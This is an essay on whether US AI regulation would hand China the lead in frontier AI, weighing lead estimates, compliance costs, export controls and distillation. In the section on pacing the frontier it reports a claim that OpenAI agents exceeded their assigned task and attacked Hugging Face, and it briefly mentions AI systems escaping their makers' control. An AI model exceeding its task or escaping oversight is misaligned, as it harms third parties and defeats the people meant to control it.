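# Would US AI Regulation Hand the Race to China, and Is a US-China AI Agreement Feasible?

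## The argument and its premises

The China objection is an argument against regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. American law does not bind China, so the argument is that American rules would slow only American developers and let China take the lead in the race to build the most capable AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, made this argument on CNN on 13 September 2026, as technology executives and lawmakers were calling for new safety measures. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days earlier, saying that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S.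 To Win*, 2026).

Johnson was speaking of a moratorium, a complete halt. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, summed up the same interview as a much wider warning about what happens if the government "begins to regulate AI development". Participants in the American debate often conflate the two. President Donald Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to limit the building of data centres, which draw complaints from residents about electricity costs, water use and noise. A halt to training, a duty to report accidents and a cap on a data centre's water use would delay American developers by very different amounts, so the objection is stronger against some of these measures than others.

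### Who builds frontier AI, and where a law stops

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, that China had one company near the frontier, DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just attracted wide attention. Others have since joined it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes JPMorgan analysts who judged that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026, though the United States still led in capability.

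These companies depend on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its data well, and training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips at once. Based on outside estimates, Amodei put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips, and he expected the contest to move to millions. The United States has a substantial lead in advanced chips, so it can influence Chinese developers through export controls in a way that it cannot through its domestic laws. These controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad or require a licence for it.

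A finished model is essentially a large file of numbers. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it, while developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download, run and modify. Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, reached three billion downloads in six months. Leavy (2026) cites this figure in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* as proof that China already leads in open-weight models. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it if it is closed, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already on thousands of private computers.

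An American statute binds companies that operate or sell in the United States. Congress could require Google and Anthropic to run a safety test, and it could forbid a Chinese company to sell an untested model to American customers, but it could not order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop training. Amodei argued that a law helps when rivals would each accept a burdensome precaution if the others did too. American companies "can all be brought under the same law", he said, so each knows that its competitors must take the same precaution. No legislature can bind both the United States and China. Amodei called their situation "Hobbesian international anarchy", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that bargains are worth little where no common power enforces them.

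### Four premises and two conclusions

Politicians seldom spell the argument out. In full it has four premises:

1. US regulation would slow American frontier development enough to matter.
2. Chinese development would go on at its own pace.
3. China would not restrain itself, by its own rules or by agreement.
4. Being overtaken by China is worse than the harms the regulation prevents.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The first, that *US regulation cannot stop the race*, follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. If Chinese developers keep going regardless of US rules, and Beijing will neither restrain them on its own nor agree to do so, then no US law can end the race, even one that places no burden on American companies.

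The other conclusion, that *the US should not regulate*, needs all four premises. In premise 1, whether a delay is "enough to matter" depends on the American lead, meaning how many months China's best models take to reach the capability that American models already have. If the lead is six months, a safety test that delays each American model by three weeks does not let China overtake the US unless the delays add up from one model to the next. The conclusion also needs premise 4 because, without it, a country might reasonably accept second place to avoid something worse.

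A little notation helps with premise 4. Write *B* for the harm that a rule prevents, *L* for the loss to the United States if China overtakes it, and Δ*p* for the amount by which the rule raises the chance of being overtaken. The rule is worth having when

*B* > Δ*p* × *L*

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about Δ*p*. Premise 4, as politicians usually state it, compares *L* with *B* and leaves out the probability. If a Chinese win would mean "no day after tomorrow," as Bessent warns, *L* is so large that even a tiny Δ*p* would be enough to reject almost any rule. But *B* can be similarly large. Some heads of AI companies speak of a 10% chance that the technology destroys humanity, and Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that an interviewer put that figure to Trump in November 2026. When both losses are that large, the decision depends on how much a particular rule changes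 the odds, and calling one of the losses unthinkable doesn't help to make it.

Premises 2 and 3 also affect *B*. If China would build the same dangerous system anyway, an American rule prevents less cross-border harm but just as much domestic harm.

Bessent's own testimony casts doubt on premise 2. He told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026 that Chinese models "distill" from American ones, "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability. If Chinese developers get some of their progress this way, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. The argument depends heavily on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which Bessent did not quantify.

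### Other policies from the same premises

People also use premises 2 and 3 to support policies other than opposing regulation. If China will not hold back and American domestic law cannot make it, one option is to slow China from outside. Bessent took this position at the same hearing, calling it "very important" to keep advanced chips from other countries. His case for chip controls requires a narrow reading of premise 2, in which Chinese developers can ignore American safety law but are still hurt by losing access to American chips.

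Another answer is a treaty, since a national law binds only one side and slowing both requires an agreement between them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly argues that slowing frontier AI will take cooperation between rival companies and rival nations. Those who favour a treaty grant that China would not slow down alone and that unilateral restraint, in which one country limits its AI development whatever the other does, would not stop the race. They deny the last words of premise 3, "or by agreement". They propose conditional restraint, in which each country limits itself only while the other verifiably does the same. Even Johnson, who rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping need to "make commitments to one another", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China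 competitive edge* (2026).

The conclusion that regulation cannot stop the race is not an objection to rules against domestic harms, because those rules have a different purpose. A law that punishes people who clone a voice to defraud pensioners, or that makes a company pay when its product injures a customer, protects Americans whether or not anyone in China slows down. An opponent would have to show that the particular law's harm to frontier AI development outweighs its benefit to the public.

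Bessent himself defends one such rule, liability for AI developers. He said that AI companies had asked for relief from it and that Congress should refuse, because the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he urged lawmakers not to give the companies a "blank check". Liability imposes costs on American developers, as other rules do. Bessent thinks nothing else would matter if China won, yet he still judged those costs worth bearing, so his version of the objection cannot be that every burden on American AI is too heavy.

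### The objection in American politics

In early 2025, Amodei described the argument as a standard reply to the AI bills that American legislators had introduced over the previous year or so.

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of premise 1 at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. After announcing that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, he told the assembled heads of state, "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) describes the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) calls it a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance's warning about regulation does not depend on there being a Chinese rival. In passages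 quoted in an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, he also credited "an open regulatory environment" for the American lead and predicted that over half of the $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. The forecast is about where the money will probably go, and it does not show that light regulation is the reason, since American universities, capital markets and chip designers could explain much of it.

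Five months later, in July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan directed federal agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulation when awarding AI-related funds. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, which limit what Chinese developers can buy. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

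Shivaram (2026), in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, noticed a change in rhetoric from the president and people around him in May 2026, after the administration had worked to root out AI regulation. In July Trump told CNBC that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible". According to Subramanian, in *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*, his reason was that burdensome restrictions might hamper American companies competing with China.

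The objection returned in its hard form in September, after Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Johnson answered that the companies could slow down if they wished, without the government telling them to. But his argument that the United States must not slow down while a rival carries on applies equally to Anthropic while OpenAI carries on. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, as a case where self-regulation failed. A law can solve this problem between companies, though not between countries, but Johnson did not want one.

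Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax". Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI, which he calls super intelligence, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." The statement appears in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In effect, the president asserted premise 3 on China's behalf.

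Trump gave his most considered version of the argument in a *60 Minutes* interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, broadcast on 8 November 2026, just after Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections (transcript in CBS News, *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview*, 2026). Asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump said that the risks were manageable and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* includes more of his reasoning: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that the level of safeguards he would accept remains unclear.

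This objection is weaker than the one Johnson made in September. Trump still asserts premises 3 and 4 without reservation. He now applies premise 1 only to rules heavy enough to make the United States lose first place, but does not say which rules those are. Lautier criticizes this position, saying that after a year of attacks on state AI laws, the president accepts only guardrails that have not been written yet.

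Outside government, Leavy has broadened the objection. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Rules that require tests before release and an owner who can recall a model would hurt American open-weight efforts even if they didn't slow progress toward superintelligence, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Bessent also wants more American open-weight models as an answer to China. On this version of premise 1, measuring how many months regulation adds to a training run would miss much of the harm.

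### Amodei's agreement, and what he concluded from it

Amodei wants AI regulation, but in the ChinaTalk interview he repeated the objection in its usual form, "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us", and called it "absolutely correct".

He did not conclude that the United States should leave AI alone. He worried about a close race, in which both countries would have every economic and military reason to press on. Americans would then face both the danger that China's systems were unsafe and the danger that China would use them to dominate. He wanted the United States to widen its lead first. It could do this by accelerating or by holding China back, and he preferred to rely more on export controls to hold China back, because accelerating leaves developers less time to be careful. In his example, the United States has a two-year lead, so it could spend six months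 making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead.

So Amodei accepts the premises only if the two countries are level. If the United States has a large enough lead, premise 1 fails, because the delay would not make it lose its position. He acknowledged that the plan might fail ("it may be futile, it may not work out"), and he has an interest in it, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that export controls would hold back. The plan also depends on the United States having a lead that large, and on American companies using it to work on safety when they could keep racing.

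He was "relatively skeptical" about a treaty, though he thought both governments should try. He guessed that agreements might make things 10% safer. He thought compelling evidence that AI threatened the United States, China and everyone else could change that, and he told those who want a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task. If he is right, premise 3 describes how China behaves given the evidence so far, and it could become false.

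### Who rejects which premise

Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, rejects premise 1 and accepts premise 4. She wants guardrails that protect children, workers and national security, "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", and so denies that the two aims conflict, but she does not estimate what such guardrails would cost. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that regulation would not set the United States back, because Chinese developers lagged well behind and relied heavily on research and technology from abroad. Both points also count against premise 2. They wrote before DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese models of 2026, so the size of the lag needs to be measured again.

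Douthat challenged premise 3 in the CBS interview. When Trump said that China had no guardrails, Douthat replied that it had those of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever President Xi says there is law. This was an odd defence of the premise, since a leader with that much power could, if he chose, restrain his country's developers faster than Congress could restrain America's. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, also doubts that Beijing shares the White House's view, and contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI where it is with Xi's position. Chinese commentators tend to reject the whole framing as a cover for holding China back.

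At Bessent's hearing, a member of Congress bluntly rejected premise 4, remarking that it does not matter who develops superintelligence first. *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, reports the exchange without naming the member. People who hold this view usually argue that a system that escapes its makers' control is as dangerous to Americans if it comes from California as if it comes from Beijing. Bessent replied that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology. His answer assumes that whoever builds such a system will be able to control it. Someone who doubts that has much less reason to care who finishes first, and a much stronger case for regulating the developers that American law can reach.

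## The size of the American lead and the cost of regulation

Testing premise 1 requires knowing how large the American lead is and how much delay a given rule would cause. Several institutes have measured the lead, but hardly anyone has published an estimate of the delay.

### What each rule asks of developers

The lightest rules require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws aimed at the largest AI companies. According to Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, they require a developer to publish a safety policy and the document setting out what its models may and may not do. The developer must also check whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, tell the government if it could, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Illinois passed its own law,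 SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei counts all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Alexander starts his cost estimate with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests. He guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and that a large company might pay $25 million for the same work. Training GPT-6, then a future model, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that the real burden was about ten times larger, around 1% of training costs, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He allows perhaps another 1% for outside audits and for technology that reports where a chip is.

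These are rough guesses by Alexander, who favours such laws. They are in money and the objection is about time, but his other figures can be used to convert the cost into time. He estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If safety rules make training 2% more expensive, the tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8 times. Assuming that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

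He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such burdens might accumulate. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply the cost of training by 2.6, which is a loss of five to ten months by the same conversion. His calculation is reassuring about the laws he looked at, but not about further rules legislators might add.

Outside audits require more of companies. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, and on 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce a process for keeping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards,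 and an independent committee of its board is to have met to review compliance. CNA gives no estimate of the cost. None of the milestones requires a company to delay a model's release during the audit, so any delay should be small.

Mandatory testing before release could cause a much longer delay. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He doesn't estimate the delay, and his comparisons leave a wide range. He models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but he also compares AI to drugs, and he notes in the same essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. Even a one-year wait would be longer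 than any lead testers have measured in 2026.

Such a rule delays a model's release, though, not necessarily its training. A company waiting for approval can still use the model internally and begin work on the next one. The company loses sales immediately, but the delay helps China catch up only if the lost revenue or the testing itself holds up later models.

Some members of Congress demand a pause or a ban. If China continues, a unilateral pause shortens the American lead by a month for every month it lasts. Alexander says most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and he quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

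Other rules apply to users of AI and are harder to place on this scale. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander worries about this law more than about the safety laws, because small organisations may give up on AI. He thinks China expects to have slightly weaker models and hopes to win by putting them to work faster in factories, schools and drones.

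A safety rule could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models, and the security that stops an AI system from escaping also helps stop Chinese spies from stealing it. The gain depends on whether having to report their security leads companies to improve it. Alexander adds that a cheap rule might prevent an accident that would otherwise lead to much heavier regulation.

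### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. On this index, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the leading open-weight models in its data, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese.

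The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI assumes that a model's probability of solving a task rises with the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from nine benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On CAISI's scale, that means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times as high.

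CAISI next tested GLM-5.2 in July, after Z.ai released it in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The gap is therefore six months overall and four months in cyber capabilities.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence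 because it has few such simulations, and says neither test supports conclusions about other capabilities.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July and beat GLM-5.2 in the same simulation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was still well short of the American frontier. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. The assessment does not convert the gap into months.

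Later estimates are mostly at the upper end of this range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months if tighter export controls and defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back.

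### Why the figures differ

The estimated size of the lead depends most on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind rather than eight. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and some of these have become too easy to separate the best models. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%.

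*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives CAISI's estimate of eight, though that may be a coincidence. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting services that degrade their performance.

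Statistical conventions account for some of the rest. Epoch generously counts an open-weight model as matching an older one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated estimates. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

Percentage gaps can also mislead. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Neither comparison shows how long the weaker model's developer will need to catch up.

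The gap looks smallest just after a strong Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after newer American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies also do not release some of their most capable models, so outside indexes cannot include them.

Alexander inferred his lead of one to two years from what goes into training the models. Chinese models have come closer than that, probably because, as he notes, most advances in one country soon spread to the other or spies steal them. His figure may be a better guide to what the United States could gain by keeping its methods secret. The tests of overall ability suggest a lead of four to eight months in 2026, though the true lead could be longer if the best American models are still unreleased.

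### How much delay a lead can absorb

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, the American lead is *T* months. A rule that causes a single delay of *d* months reduces the lead to *T* − *d* months. A rule that permanently slows American progress by a fraction *s* shortens the lead by *s* months every month, so the lead is gone after *T*/*s* months. Both formulas assume that China's pace does not change.

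| Lead | After one delay of three weeks | After one delay of six months | A lasting 10% slowdown uses it up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 months | China ahead by 2 months | 40 months |
| 8 months | 7.3 months | 2 months | 80 months |
| 18 months | 17.3 months | 12 months | 180 months |

A three-week test could cause either a one-time delay or a lasting slowdown. If the company trains its next model during the test, it loses three weeks once. If it cannot start the next model until the test is over, and would otherwise finish one every four months, each cycle takes 4.7 months instead of 4. That slows the company by about 15%, which would use up a four-month lead in a little over two years. Legislators can influence which happens, for example by letting training continue during a review.

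The lead also changes for reasons unrelated to American rules. Epoch's average lag rose from three months for 2023 to October 2025 to four months in 2026, while AISI's cyber figure fell by two to three months within about a year. A loss of a few days from disclosure laws would be impossible to detect among changes of that size. Premise 1 is therefore a weak objection to disclosure laws and probably to audits, but a strong objection to a unilateral pause of six months or more. Its strength against testing before release depends on how long the tests take and what a company may do while it waits.

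### The lead as a limit on slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He argued that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that in July OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

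The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with other governments, including China's. Training would continue under this plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development.

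In the second step, Amodei wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". In the notation above, *d* must stay below *T*. That is why he still wants a wider lead, as he did in 2025, and backs export controls and measures against the theft and distillation of American models.

He also hopes that slowing down could buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is hard to reconcile with his own ceiling, because a lead of four to eight months is too short for even a one-year delay. Alexander's compute estimate would leave enough room, so the plan's prospects depend partly on whether compute or benchmarks are the right measure of the lead. If benchmarks are, the United States would have to widen its lead considerably or get China to slow down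 as well.

Opponents of a slowdown think the US has no lead to spare. Leavy calls the plan a gift to China and endorses Trump's reply to it, "whoever wins AI wins". Any delay does shorten the lead if China's pace stays the same. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, described the gap to The Korea Times as "narrow and fragile", and each month matters more when the lead is narrow. But calling every slowdown a gift ignores the difference between a three-week audit and a year-long halt.

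Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better. If no lead is ever enough, "get ahead first" can always be used as an argument against regulation, whatever the benchmarks show.

Qian also examines the strengths that people expect to help China catch up during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does not make up for its lack of advanced chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies also do not have much more training text than American ones, because developers in both countries rely on largely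 the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian concludes that none of these strengths would change which country leads at the frontier during a slowdown. If so, the assumption that China's pace would stay constant is reasonable, and may even overstate that pace.

The opposite complaint is that a few months would add too little safety. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's IPO to saying that "pacing is nowhere near enough". People who hold the latter view want to stop the technology altogether. They can point out that Amodei speaks of a year or two, and that nobody has shown how much risk four or eight months of extra work would remove. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in effect that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model,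 how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good reason to want the time, but it does not establish how much is enough.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that the American lead matters so much. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide who is stronger. If it would not, a rule that shortened the American lead by two months would do little strategic harm. He also shares the doubt that a country could control a very powerful AI it had built.

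## How American decisions affect Chinese AI development

Chinese developers buy or rent American chips, train on the outputs of American models, learn from American research and sell to American users, so American decisions can affect them in several ways. The government can use export controls to deny chips to China without slowing any American developer, whereas a safety rule such as a testing law affects China only by changing what American companies build, publish and sell. The effects of export controls can therefore disprove Premise 2, that Chinese development goes on at its own pace whatever the United States does, but they are poor evidence of what a testing law would do.

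### Chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its 2022 and 2023 rules aim to limit China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says that round of controls aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

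President Trump then loosened one part, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China if the US government received a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now decides case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's performance. The conditions in the Federal Register include a laboratory check of every shipment and a list of remote users with Chinese parent companies. A licence doesn't oblige Chinese companies to buy the chips, so the policy speeds up Chinese training only to the extent that they do.

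Chinese companies could also rent access to advanced chips. Before November 2026, American rules required a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rules covered chip sales but not remote access. Alibaba and ByteDance used this gap to train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter controls.

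The Commerce Department may have left a second gap in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for chip exports worldwide. A year later, it issued guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences even for their operations abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the intervening year as an open door, and reports that it is unclear how many chips were exported this way. But lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as mostly a clarification of existing rules.

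### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental gap with an interim rule that took effect in November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. They can both be right because the newest chips are more than twice as powerful. The 750-chip figure is about 1.5% of the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025, so a company below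 the threshold would have far too little computing power to train frontier models.

The rule counts linked data centres as one, and it covers companies that train models for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier cannot claim ignorance if a data centre withholds information about its customers, because BIS will presume that the supplier knew. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and its suppliers report the shipments monthly.

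A Chinese company could still avoid the licence requirement by renting less than the threshold at many unconnected sites. This would work for small experiments or for answering users' questions, but hardly for one large training run. BIS may also grant licences, and it exempts commercial recommendation systems. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. That period runs until mid-February 2027, so it is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

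China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The dispute was still open when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the rule's release (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). These protests are weak evidence that the rule will hurt China, since Beijing would probably object to a symbolic rule too.

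### Smuggling and China's own chips

Export controls do not stop every chip. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

Whether smuggling defeats the controls depends on its scale. In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they were designed to stop China getting the millions of chips he expected frontier training to need in 2026 or 2027, not a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but that ten billion is hard to hide. The Supermicro case falls between those amounts, and prosecutors found it. But Amodei was writing about chips that cross a border, and renting chips abroad on a large scale avoids the difficulty of hiding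 them, so the November rule matters more than the seizure of any one shipment.

Making its own chips would also free China from the controls. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share can fall without Huawei making less, because Nvidia's output should grow faster. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

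Critics of the controls reply that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and force its developers to find more efficient methods. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence so far that either is large. Beijing began its main chip programmes years before 2022. An unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow self-sufficiency. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's engineering advances were real but that the controls were not their main cause. Anthropic adds that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which require many chips. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls. A domestic industry that takes ten years to mature would also not show up in forecasts for 2027.

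### Copying through distillation

A slowdown at American companies would slow Chinese ones most directly through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many thousands of tasks, including the reasoning steps where it can get them. These answers replace training examples that people would otherwise have to write, or that the weaker model would have to find by trial and error. A developer can only distil a model that already exists and that it can access.

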